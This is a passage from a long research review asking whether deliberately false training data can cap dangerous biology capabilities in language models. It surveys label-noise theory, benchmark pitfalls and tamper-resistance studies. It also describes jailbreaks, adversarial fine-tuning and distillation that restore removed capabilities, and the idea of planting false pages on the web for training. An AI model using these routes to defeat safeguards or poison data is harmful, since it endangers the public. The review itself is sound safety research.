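# Can deliberately corrupted training data reliably cap dangerous model capabilities?

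## What is being proposed, and what would count as success?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet. Some of that text covers science that bears on weapons. Developers would like a model that helps with almost everything but is useless for, say, work on dangerous pathogens. Their usual methods leave the ability inside the model and add safeguards around it. A capability cap would limit what the model can do in a chosen field, and is meant to hold even when someone tries to remove it. One proposal for making such a cap is to corrupt the training data by replacing true text about the hazardous field with noise or falsehoods, so that the model learns the field incorrectly.

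The matter has become more pressing as models have got better at biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They call the evidence of real-world help mixed. Anthropic goes further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, treating the model as able to help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. However, it judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

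Fable and Mythos have identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but different guards. Anyone can use Fable, whose guards include classifiers that check conversations as they happen. Vetted researchers can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Such guards block some honest users' requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. A company can loosen a guard that proves too strict or lift it for a customer it trusts, but it can do neither with a cap in the weights. The cap would deny help with pathogens to a thief who stole the weights, but also to a vaccine laboratory, unless the company trained a second model.

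### How a model acquires facts and skills

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

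A network learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Across thousands of cookbooks, "dough rises because the yeast gives off" tends to continue with "carbon dioxide", so a network makes smaller errors if it gives those words a high probability. It learns skills the same way, since the next line of a worked calculation is easier to predict for a network whose internal steps resemble the calculation. There is no separate list of facts that an engineer could open and edit. Corrupting the data relies on the fact that training checks predictions only against the text, whether or not the text is true. If all the cookbooks said that salt makes dough rise, the network would come to give "salt" a high probability.

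Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or adapt a general model to a speciality such as radiology. Researchers disagree about how deeply it changes a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. If that is right, any cap a developer adds late may be easy to remove. False biology taught by fine-tuning would leave the true biology underneath, so developers would have to introduce the corruption during pretraining for it to last.

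### The Rodriguez proposal

Christopher Rodriguez proposed the idea in October 2023 in *How Can We Stop Large Language Models from Being Used for Biological Terrorism?*, a four-week project for the Pandemics course run by BlueDot, an educational organisation. He considers two existing defences too weak. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions, but clever prompts and direct tampering with the weights get round the refusals. "Corpus censorship", his name for leaving dangerous material out of the training data, fails when the user supplies the missing information afterwards, by fine-tuning or by pasting it into the conversation. He calls this data supplementation. He adds that both defences are labour-intensive and make the model less useful to ordinary people.

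To complement those defences, he proposes injecting disinformation about dangerous topics, so that the model would give faulty protocols or a muddled account of where biodefence is weak. He even hopes for errors that would lead a plotter to attract the attention of the authorities. Above all, he expects the errors to last because the disinformation would be "stably incorporated into a model". It would come back whenever the topic came up, even if the user had jailbroken the model (used a prompt or other trick to get past its refusals), fine-tuned it or given it correct documents.

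The proposal depends on that expectation, which is more plausible for jailbreaks than for fine-tuning. A jailbreak makes a model answer but does nothing to correct the answer, so it is easy to believe that errors would outlast it. Fine-tuning changes weights by the same procedure that put the falsehood there, and there's no obvious reason why a false sentence learned early should stick better than a true one learned later. For Rodriguez's proposal to work, a wrong belief has to be harder to overwrite than a gap is to fill. O'Brien and colleagues also suspected this before they mixed corrupted biology papers into a model's training data. They reasoned that if ignorance makes a model resistant to tampering, active misinformation should make it more so.

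His complaint about labour is no reason to prefer corrupting the material to leaving it out, because a developer who wants to replace hazardous documents with false ones must first find them, and "censorship" requires the same search. O'Brien and colleagues automated that search using less than 1% of the computation that went into training. A developer can skip the search and just add false documents, but then the true ones stay in and the model learns from both. This assumes that the developer does the corrupting. An outsider might also plant false pages on the public web and wait for a company to collect them, but that plan has its own difficulties.

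There is some evidence that wrong advice would hinder the people it is meant to hinder. When Anthropic's testers worked through weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1, the model made unintended mistakes, including scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others tended to carry them forward. So plausible errors may well stop a novice, but they would be less effective against a trained biologist, who can challenge the model's answers.

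The proposal makes three testable claims. A model trained on corrupted text should do worse in the target domain, where the developer wants performance to fall, than the same model trained on clean text. It should do equally well in all other fields, called the retained domains. And the lost ability should be hard for an attacker to restore, ideally harder than teaching the field to a model that never saw it. That last comparison is the standard for success, because the developer can already get such a model by leaving the material out. If the corrupted model is no harder to repair than that one, writing large amounts of false biology has gained the developer nothing, and the model also misinforms people.

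### Kinds of corruption

"Deliberately wrong text" covers several kinds of text, which may not work equally well. Bread is a harmless topic for illustrating them.

Random noise is error without a pattern. Examples include scrambling the words of an article, or shuffling the answers to a baking quiz so that "What makes dough rise?" is paired with "salt" in one copy and "steam" in the next. Label noise means wrong answers attached to training examples, whether or not the errors follow a pattern.

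Subtle factual errors change a document's details but leave it looking real. For example, one recipe might set the oven forty degrees too cool, while another, altered separately, gets the temperature right but the yeast wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alter biology papers this way, so that a non-expert would notice nothing odd. They also had it write a cruder version that radically changed the content and constantly referred to school-level cell biology. In both cases the model rewrote the papers piecemeal, and nothing kept the errors consistent between papers.

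With a coherent falsehood, the training documents agree with each other. Every cookbook and chemistry primer says that salt makes bread rise, the recipes give matching quantities, and the advice pages recommend more salt for a flat loaf. Developers produce this consistency through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many documents that all treat the chosen claim as true and the developer trains on them. Anthropic's alignment team published a proof of concept in 2025, which encouraged O'Brien and colleagues to try their own version.

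Training a model on plausible but incompetent instructions is meant to change how it responds to requests. Each training example pairs a request with an answer that complies willingly but doesn't work. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this on two small models, using rewritten answers to harmful requests. They suspect that corrupted data affects a model's factual knowledge differently from its habits of response. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a willingness to comply or a rude tone requires no precise knowledge.

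Data filtering removes documents or words about a dangerous field before training, without putting anything false in their place. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a short online essay mostly about cybersecurity, argues that such knowledge is narrow and self-contained, so a small classifier could find it and most users would never miss it. The essay grants that some risk would remain, since a model that learns well enough could pick the material up again from the internet, but it places that prospect some way off. Bengio and colleagues describe agents with web browsers as products in growing use, so the prospect is no longer far off.

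A commenter on the essay objected that a model without knowledge of attacks would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore its warnings. The author replied that writing safe code requires different knowledge from attacking it. Whoever is right about code, the objection is stronger against corruption, because a developer can train a model that lacks knowledge to flag the gap, while a corrupted model presents wrong answers as if they were right. A student revising for a microbiology exam would have no way to tell that an answer was wrong.

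Unlearning changes a model that has already learned the material so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this by disrupting the network's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it close to the original on harmless text. They preferred unlearning to filtering partly because a company that serves a model over the internet can apply unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning.

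### Three situations

Whether a cap holds depends on what the other person has in hand.

A user with only a chat window can attack the model only through prompts. These may be jailbreaks or, as in one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, sixteen solved questions placed before the real one to help the model answer it. The company can monitor the conversation, block it and ban the account, so a cap only has to add some protection to existing defences.

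None of that applies to someone who holds the weights. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall them after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. Theft would put a closed model in the same position, which is why Anthropic counts security against weight theft among its protections against biological misuse. The main danger is adversarial fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning done to restore what the developer removed. Tamper resistance is the amount of adversarial fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. Researchers have tested it with very different amounts, which alone can make a safeguard look strong in one paper and weak in another. In the earlier studies of dual-use biology that O'Brien and colleagues list, the longest attack ranged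 from 8 to 3,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Their own went to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, about 17 hours of work for two high-end chips.

Even without hostile intent, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may revive the model's knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text to test whether the safeguards would hold.

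The third case is a model that can look things up. Search tools, or a user who pastes in an article, can give the model the true account when it is answering. O'Brien and colleagues test this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, asking the model one question about each, once with the abstract and once without. Access to the text weakens filtering, because the model can read what it was never taught. The effect on corruption is less clear, because the text now contradicts what the model learned in training, and Rodriguez is betting that the training will prevail. O'Brien and colleagues offer the partial reassurance that a person who can find the text could have read it without the model. That seems right for single facts, but less so for a novice who needs help understanding the text. Bengio and colleagues note that models let novices find such information and put it in context faster than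 internet searches do.

### Measuring success

Researchers can't reasonably test a cap by asking a model for weapons, so they test related knowledge. They usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark published by Li and colleagues. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of truly hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The whole benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to make.

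Li and colleagues say that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails the test probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model that passes may still be unable to combine its facts into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Corrupted training data makes a low score less informative, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers can fail the test while the right answers are still recoverable from its weights. A low score before any attack therefore proves little. Pure guessing yields 25%, so a score well below that suggests the model has learned specific wrong answers.

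Scores can also be too high, because some multiple-choice questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They then gave three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the 1,273. The team excluded those and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. A model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the 405 excluded questions and 43% on the robust ones. One trained on heavily filtered data still scored 49% on the excluded questions. Anyone using the full test will underrate a cap that works, because models can earn part of the score without knowing the biology.

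The opposite mistake is to read a low score as missing knowledge when altered training may only have made the model worse at handling the question format. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust set and the gap between them remained, so trouble with the format did not explain the gap in that case. A study of corrupted data needs the same control.

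Fill-in questions, which researchers call cloze questions, do away with the options. The model gets only the question, and the researcher computes how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. With no options to compare, the model can't use most of the tricks. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full multiple-choice test but only 36% on the 1,076 questions that could be asked this way.

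Loss on held-out text can be measured without test questions. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of genuine articles that the model never saw in training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises by 0.3 (in natural logarithms), the model gives the true next token about a quarter less probability on average. The measure is smooth and picks up small changes. But most of what makes a scientific article predictable is grammar and house style, and a model can learn both from well-made false papers, so a corrupted model could have most of its facts wrong with little increase in loss.

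O'Brien and colleagues tested the retained domains with MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. They reported results for 53 subjects, excluding the most closely related biology, and scored high-school and college biology separately. The biology results deserve closer attention because false virology would presumably damage a model's knowledge of ordinary biology long before its knowledge of law or history.

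None of these tests resembles an actual project. Anthropic has experts work through whole scenarios with a model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Biology reviewers gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. A cap on a leading model would have to lower ratings like these, and a lower quiz score is only indirect evidence that the cap would do so.

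That leaves recovery cost, which is the data, computation or money needed to bring a degraded model back to the level of an undegraded one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect good data to be the real obstacle. Their own attack used 24,453 documents that came with WMDP, and they guess that building a comparable collection might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. That guess may be too high, because an attacker with access to a strong, unguarded model might be able to replace the experts through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples.

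Any measurement of the effort needed to recover a capability is an upper limit, because it is based on the best attack so far and a better attack could take less.

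## Why can a model learn the right answers from mostly wrong labels?

Experiments on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, have shown that a model trained on wrong data often still gives right answers. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used three standard collections of labelled pictures. They kept every correctly labelled picture and, for each one, added a chosen number of examples with random labels. Then they tested the trained networks on correctly labelled pictures.

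On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly after training on 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten categories, a network reached about 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which is harder, the right category was among the network's five best guesses about 70% of the time with five random labels per clean one. Larger networks tended to cope better, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached only 40% on MNIST at the highest ratio of random to clean labels. This pattern makes it less likely that noise would hold back a very large model.

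Counting the labels helps explain the digit result. If a picture of a 7 appears once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one, about ten of the random labels fall on each of the ten digits, including 7. The label "7" then appears about 11 times, and every other label about 10 times. About 90 of the 101 labels are wrong, but they are spread across nine digits, so the correct label is still the most common.

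### How random errors cancel

For each training example, the algorithm computes a gradient, which is the direction to shift the weights to make the given label more probable. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and shifts the weights in that average direction. A 7 labelled "3" pulls the network towards "3", and one labelled "9" pulls it towards "9". Over many examples, the pulls from wrong labels add up to no preference for any digit, while the correct labels all pull towards "7".

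Rolnick and colleagues express this as a formula. With α random labels per clean one, the average loss for a picture is

loss = 1/(1+α) × [−log p(right answer)] + α/(1+α) × [average of −log p(k) over all categories k]

where p is the probability that the network gives to a category. The first term is smallest when the network puts all its probability on the right answer, and the second when it spreads its probability evenly. More noise gives the second term more weight, which makes the network less confident but never favours a particular wrong answer. When the team trained a small network directly on this formula, which imitates an infinitely large batch, its accuracy did not fall as α rose.

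Real batches are finite, so the wrong labels don't cancel out perfectly. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 in most of their experiments. With 100 noisy examples for each clean one, such a batch contains only one or two clean examples on average. They describe the noise as shrinking the effective batch size. Larger batches made their networks more robust, and noisier data required smaller training steps.

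Imperfect cancellation also explains why a network needs a minimum number of clean examples. Chance alone shifts the counts for a single picture by several votes, so a lead of one vote means little unless the network pools many similar pictures. If the pool contains N clean examples and M random ones, the lead grows in proportion to N and the chance fluctuations in proportion to √M, so success should depend roughly on N/√M. In the digit experiments, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. N/√M is about 14 in both cases. Over the whole range of noise levels, the number of clean labels needed rose slightly faster than this rule predicts.

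A one-vote lead is enough for a classifier because it outputs only its most probable label. Chatbots usually draw each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A language model that had learned the digit data perfectly would give "7" a probability of 11/101, so it would produce the right answer about one time in nine. Most users would think it was incompetent. But anyone with the weights could make the model always output its most probable token, which would recover the right answer without further training. Diluting the data with random errors could therefore hide an ability from ordinary users without capping it.

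### How much random noise is too much?

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a formal version of the vote-counting argument. Suppose there are K categories, each label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other categories. If η is below (K−1)/K, a suitable classifier trained on the noisy labels approaches the lowest error rate possible on clean data as the number of examples grows without limit. For ten categories the threshold is 0.9. In the digit example η is 90/101, or about 0.891, just below the threshold.

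The proof takes a few lines. Let p(k) be the true probability that a picture belongs to category k. The probability that its noisy label is k is then

q(k) = η/(K−1) + [1 − η − η/(K−1)] × p(k)

The bracket is positive exactly when η is below the threshold, and then the category with the highest p also has the highest q. In the digit example the bracket is 1/101, so the noise shrinks the gaps between categories about a hundredfold but leaves their order unchanged.

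The example's η had to fall below (K−1)/K because, on average, one random label in K is correct by chance. Even a million random labels per clean one would leave η slightly below that threshold, so no amount of dilution with uniformly random labels can prevent a learner with unlimited data from learning the right answers.

The theorem's assumptions are strong, though. It requires unlimited data, evenly spread errors, and a classifier whose estimated probabilities converge on the true ones as the data grow (an L1-consistent classifier). Earlier proofs show that certain networks meet the last requirement under particular training conditions. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce those conditions in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but accuracy still declined only slowly until the noise neared the threshold.

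The data requirement matters more in practice. For two categories, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) derives a sufficient number of examples that grows as 1/(1−2η)², where η is the fraction of wrong labels. This number is 25 times as large as with clean labels if 40% of labels are wrong, and 2,500 times as large if 49% are. Photographs of cats are plentiful enough to meet this requirement, but if only a few hundred documents describe a specialised technique, they may not be enough.

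### Where the robustness ends

The argument so far relies on the wrong labels being scattered across different classes. Rolnick and colleagues tested less scattered errors, using 20 noisy labels per clean one and making one wrong digit increasingly common until it was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally common.

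*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculates when the right label stops being the most common one. If the wrong labels for each category are spread evenly over s other categories, this happens once the share of wrong labels passes s/(s+1). That threshold is 90% with nine alternatives but only 50% with one. By this reasoning, a few wrong labels that agree can do more damage than many that are scattered.

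Their results on CIFAR-10 closely match the calculation. The figures below are for networks trained with CleanLab, a method meant to find and discard mislabelled examples.

| Wrong labels spread over | Predicted tipping point | Accuracy at 20% wrong | at 40% | at 60% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 other category | 50% | 88% | 83% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 other categories | 67% | 89% | 86% | 73% | 8% |
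| 5 other categories | 83% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 51% |

Accuracy falls abruptly. With one alternative, the network loses five points as corruption rises from 20% to 40%, then more than sixty as it rises from 40% to 60%. A developer who corrupted somewhat too little of the data might therefore see hardly any effect. In the bottom row, accuracy has already fallen to 51% just short of the predicted tipping point, as expected when data are limited.

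An overall error rate can also be misleading, because the vote is among similar examples. A dataset with 10% wrong labels overall may have nearly all the labels wrong for one kind of picture. Oyen and colleagues created such errors in artificial data by flipping the labels of the clearest examples in each category to the most plausible wrong alternative. Accuracy fell significantly with 10% to 20% of the labels wrong. The effect was much weaker on photographs, where they chose the flips by visual similarity. At 20% wrong labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 87% and 90%, within two percentage points of the results for flips that didn't depend on the individual picture.

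Diochnos presents an older proof by Kearns and Li that errors concentrated on one topic can make that topic impossible to learn. In the proof, two theories agree about everything except one topic, which makes up a share ε of the examples. An adversary who can tamper with a share η of all the examples replaces each of them with a wrongly labeled example about that topic. Once η reaches ε/(1+ε), the learner sees right and wrong labels on the topic equally often, and no algorithm can tell which theory is true, however much data it has. If the topic makes up 1% of the data, the adversary needs to corrupt just under 1% of all the examples. Diochnos also shows that an adversary who can change only the labels, and only on examples picked by chance, does no more damage than random flipping at the same rate, because that adversary can't choose the topic.

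This is the best support that the theory of label noise offers for Rodriguez's proposal. A developer who corrupts the literature on dangerous pathogens also chooses the topic, and can make errors overwhelmingly common there while they remain a tiny fraction of the training data as a whole. But the proof covers only questions with two possible answers, where all errors agree. A scientific statement can be wrong in many ways, and errors that differ would cancel out again.

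Label errors can follow a consistent pattern even when no adversary designs them. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) had an existing medical AI model label images and trained smaller networks on its labels. They compared the results with training on labels that had random errors at the same rate. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. The AI model's errors lowered AUC more than random errors did, by 0.09 to 0.11 on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 on skin images. On chest X-rays, they did slightly less harm than random errors because the model's rough separation of normal from abnormal images carried information about many separate diseases.

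The slide experiment also qualifies the earlier finding that larger networks resist noise better. When Xu and colleagues trained six networks with 8 million to 89 million weights on mostly machine-made labels, all six scored within 0.024 of one another. A larger network can average out random errors better, but it still learns its teacher's consistent mistakes.

### Adding errors and removing truths

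Rolnick and colleagues left all the clean examples in place. In most earlier experiments, researchers had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so adding noise also removed correct labels. In the best known of these, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each CIFAR-10 picture a random label with probability p and raised p from 0 to 1. Accuracy on new pictures fell steadily, reaching 10%, the rate expected from guessing, when every label was random.

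The digit thresholds imply that replacing correct labels with random ones does more harm than adding random labels at the same ratio. If a developer starts with 10,000 correctly labelled digits and adds 100,000 random labels, there are ten random labels for every correct one. The network needs only about 2,000 correct labels at that ratio, so it should still exceed 90% accuracy. If the developer instead reaches that ratio by replacing labels, keeping the total at 10,000, only about 909 correct labels remain, less than half of what the network needs.

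Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct examples damages learning more than gaining wrong ones. The N/√M rule suggests why, since halving the number of clean examples halves the ratio, but a developer who kept them all would have to quadruple the number of random ones to do the same damage.

Anyone who proposes to corrupt a scientific literature therefore has to say which procedure they mean. Scattering false papers among true ones is dilution, which is a weak method if the errors are random. Rewriting true papers to make them false removes signal as well as adding noise, and the removal may cause most of the effect. If a model trained on the rewritten papers does badly in the target domain, the developer would have to compare it with a model trained without those papers to tell whether the falsehoods contributed.

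In this account, noise still has some use because it raises the number of true examples that a network needs. It might keep the network from learning a topic, but only if a search had found all but a few of the documents on that topic.

In Zhang and colleagues' better-known result, their main network learned the assigned label for 100% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures even when the labels were completely random, though it scored 9.8% on new pictures. Another network learned 95% of more than a million random labels on ImageNet. With no pattern to find, it could only have memorised them. When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorised the wrong ones and still learned the pattern in the rest. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this as an unsolved puzzle, because under classical theory, models flexible enough to fit pure noise should do badly on new cases.

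A corrupted model may memorise the false papers it trained on and repeat every falsehood when asked about them, yet still answer new questions in the field correctly. To find out whether the model has lost the underlying ability, a developer testing a cap has to ask questions that the false papers did not directly answer.

### From pictures to text

Language models behave in a similar way on simple arithmetic. The models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. At first they gave the correct answer (5485 in this example) even to problems they had only seen with a wrong one. Later they memorised the wrong answers but kept near-perfect accuracy on new problems. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order. Its models memorised the training data quickly, the wrong answers faster than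 the right ones, and learned the general rule only much later. In both studies, the models ended up with both the general rule and the memorised wrong answers.

A model can learn the rule for addition from thousands of clean examples, so it can work out that 7143 is wrong. Some scientific knowledge also follows rules that a model can learn this way, but much of it doesn't. If the few pages that give an obscure compound's boiling point are false, a model can't derive the correct value from the rest of a chemistry corpus. Corruption and deletion should therefore both work better on isolated facts than on general reasoning.

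Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, came closer to ordinary language-model training. They trained small models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text, after swapping half the tokens in some of the passages for random ones. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = B/(D^β × Q^γ) + a constant

Here D is the number of tokens, Q is the share of passages left intact, and B, β and γ are fitted constants. For web text, γ was about 0.40. Subramanyam and colleagues take this low value to mean that models are much more robust than label-noise theory predicts, perhaps because language is redundant and a damaged passage still carries useful context.

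That reading overstates the robustness, because γ describes the effect on loss, and extra data also has a weak effect on loss (β, like γ, is about 0.40). Solving the formula for the equivalent amount of clean text gives D × Q^(γ/β), which is nearly D × Q. With half the passages scrambled, the model did about as well as if it had trained on half as much clean text, compared with about a quarter under the theory of random labels. Scrambling therefore did less damage than expected under that theory, but about as much as deleting the same passages would have done by the same formula. In a companion test on translation, where the team blanked out half the tokens in the damaged pairs, the equivalent amount of clean data was a little over 60%.

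This is consistent with the suspicion that removal accounts for most of the effect, but the evidence is limited. The scrambled passages kept half of their original tokens, and the team never scrambled more than half of the passages. They also measured how well the models predicted general text, which reveals little about how well the models know any one subject.

Researchers have recently had a similar argument about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and a grader rewards good attempts. Some reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well when every answer used for grading was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes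 the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in another form. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8% to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

The model's apparent extreme robustness therefore came partly from truths hidden in the false data, and a developer writing false biology could also leave truths in by mistake. But the wrong answers mainly stopped the model from improving and did not remove the mathematics it already knew. Replacing the stored answers with random numbers did more damage, leaving the model worse than it was before the training.

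In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about a grader that makes fresh random errors. Their theory predicts that if the grader accepts a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones, noise slows learning but leaves the final accuracy unchanged. If it accepts a larger share of wrong solutions, the model learns to be wrong. Their experiments on Python programming showed the reversal where the two shares were equal, as predicted. This doesn't really conflict with Zhu and Kang, because a false stored answer rejects the correct solution every time the problem comes up, so repetition cannot average out the mistake as it can with fresh random errors.

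These results don't transfer neatly to false documents, partly because a document has no single label. A rewritten paper may contain one false temperature among hundreds of true statements, and the model still learns about the field from the true ones. It's also unclear how many different wrong answers the errors would be spread across. If they were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the threshold from Priebe and colleagues would be 99.999%. But only a short list of false temperatures would be believable, and the calculation by Oyen and colleagues shows that a short list quickly lowers the tipping point.

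The language model that writes the false papers may further narrow the range of wrong answers. Piecemeal rewriting of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used should scatter the errors, but a model changing "37 degrees" in a thousand papers may well use the same replacement in many of them. Its errors would then resemble the consistent mistakes that Xu and colleagues found in machine-made labels, and would do more harm than the number of false statements suggests.

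## Are consistent falsehoods harder for a language model to ignore than random errors?

Plain gibberish, the most scattered kind of error, does little harm to language models. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 8 billion tokens of web text, to which they added sequences of randomly drawn tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when gibberish made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. These figures overstate the harm from the gibberish itself, because the models trained on it also saw less real text. The gap shrank when the team compared models that had trained on equal amounts of real text.

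Their mathematical explanation assumes that gibberish and real text never begin the same way. After a few nonsense tokens, a model can distinguish gibberish from real text, so it can learn to predict more nonsense there without changing its predictions for ordinary sentences. A false biology paper breaks this assumption because it may be identical to a true paper until it gives a wrong temperature. At that point, the model has to divide its probability between the wrong temperature and the correct one.

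Noise can also damage a model while raising its loss only slightly. Ru and colleagues used their models' internal features to sort texts by sentiment and topic. Average accuracy was 71.2% with no gibberish in the training data and 71.3% when 20% of the data was uniformly random gibberish. It fell to 69.8% when 5% of the data was gibberish drawn mostly from about 2,000 neighbouring entries in the 50,000-token vocabulary, even though this patterned noise raised the loss less than uniform noise did. The drop disappeared with a slightly more elaborate classifier, so it is only weak evidence that patterned noise is worse. None of the four tasks tested factual knowledge.

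Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual knowledge directly by training models on invented biographies and calculating how many bits of information about the people each model had stored. (One bit answers one yes-or-no question.) The models stored about two bits per weight when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per weight when it came up 100 times.

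They then diluted the data so that seven-eighths of it was biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models stored only about a twentieth as much of them as before. Repeating the facts 1,000 times made up for most of this loss, bringing storage to a factor of 1.3 below the level reached with 100 appearances in undiluted data.

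Only varied junk had this effect. When the junk biographies covered just 1,000 people, repeated many times, the models learned the useful facts as well as before. Putting a special token at the start of each useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", also reduced the harm. With 100 appearances of each useful biography, the loss of storage fell from twentyfold to twofold. With 300, the models stored as much as they had from 100 appearances without junk.

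The junk biographies did their damage by taking up training, without contradicting anything. Such corruption would presumably slow the learning of any rarely stated fact, including the symptoms of rare diseases. It also required seven parts junk to one part useful text across the whole training set, which no developer would accept for the sake of one field. The result with the special token matters more for a capability cap, because it shows that a model can learn to distinguish between its sources. If the false papers have a recognisable style, the model may keep what it learns from them separate from what it learns elsewhere.

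The errors in a false paper can reveal that it is false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that, in a collection of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that has detected one error can therefore predict the text better by treating further errors as more likely.

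The team then trained small networks on an artificial language in which each example stated two facts, either both right or both random. The networks first memorised the facts, then developed an internal signal that separated true examples from false ones, and they became less confident after an error. By the same mechanism, a paper with dozens of unrelated alterations might give a large model dozens of clues that it is unreliable. But "true" in this experiment means only the most common answer in the training data, so the signal depends on the real papers remaining in that data.

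### When a false answer is as common as the true one

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared equal numbers of random and consistent falsehoods. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared in the training data twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution containing an error. In one version of the data, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all errors on a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The models were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

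Earlier studies usually checked whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. But varied wrong answers split the vote, as scattered image labels do. Suppose the errors take ten forms. A model that merely copies the frequencies in its data gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the right answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov instead adds up all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have written:

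share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

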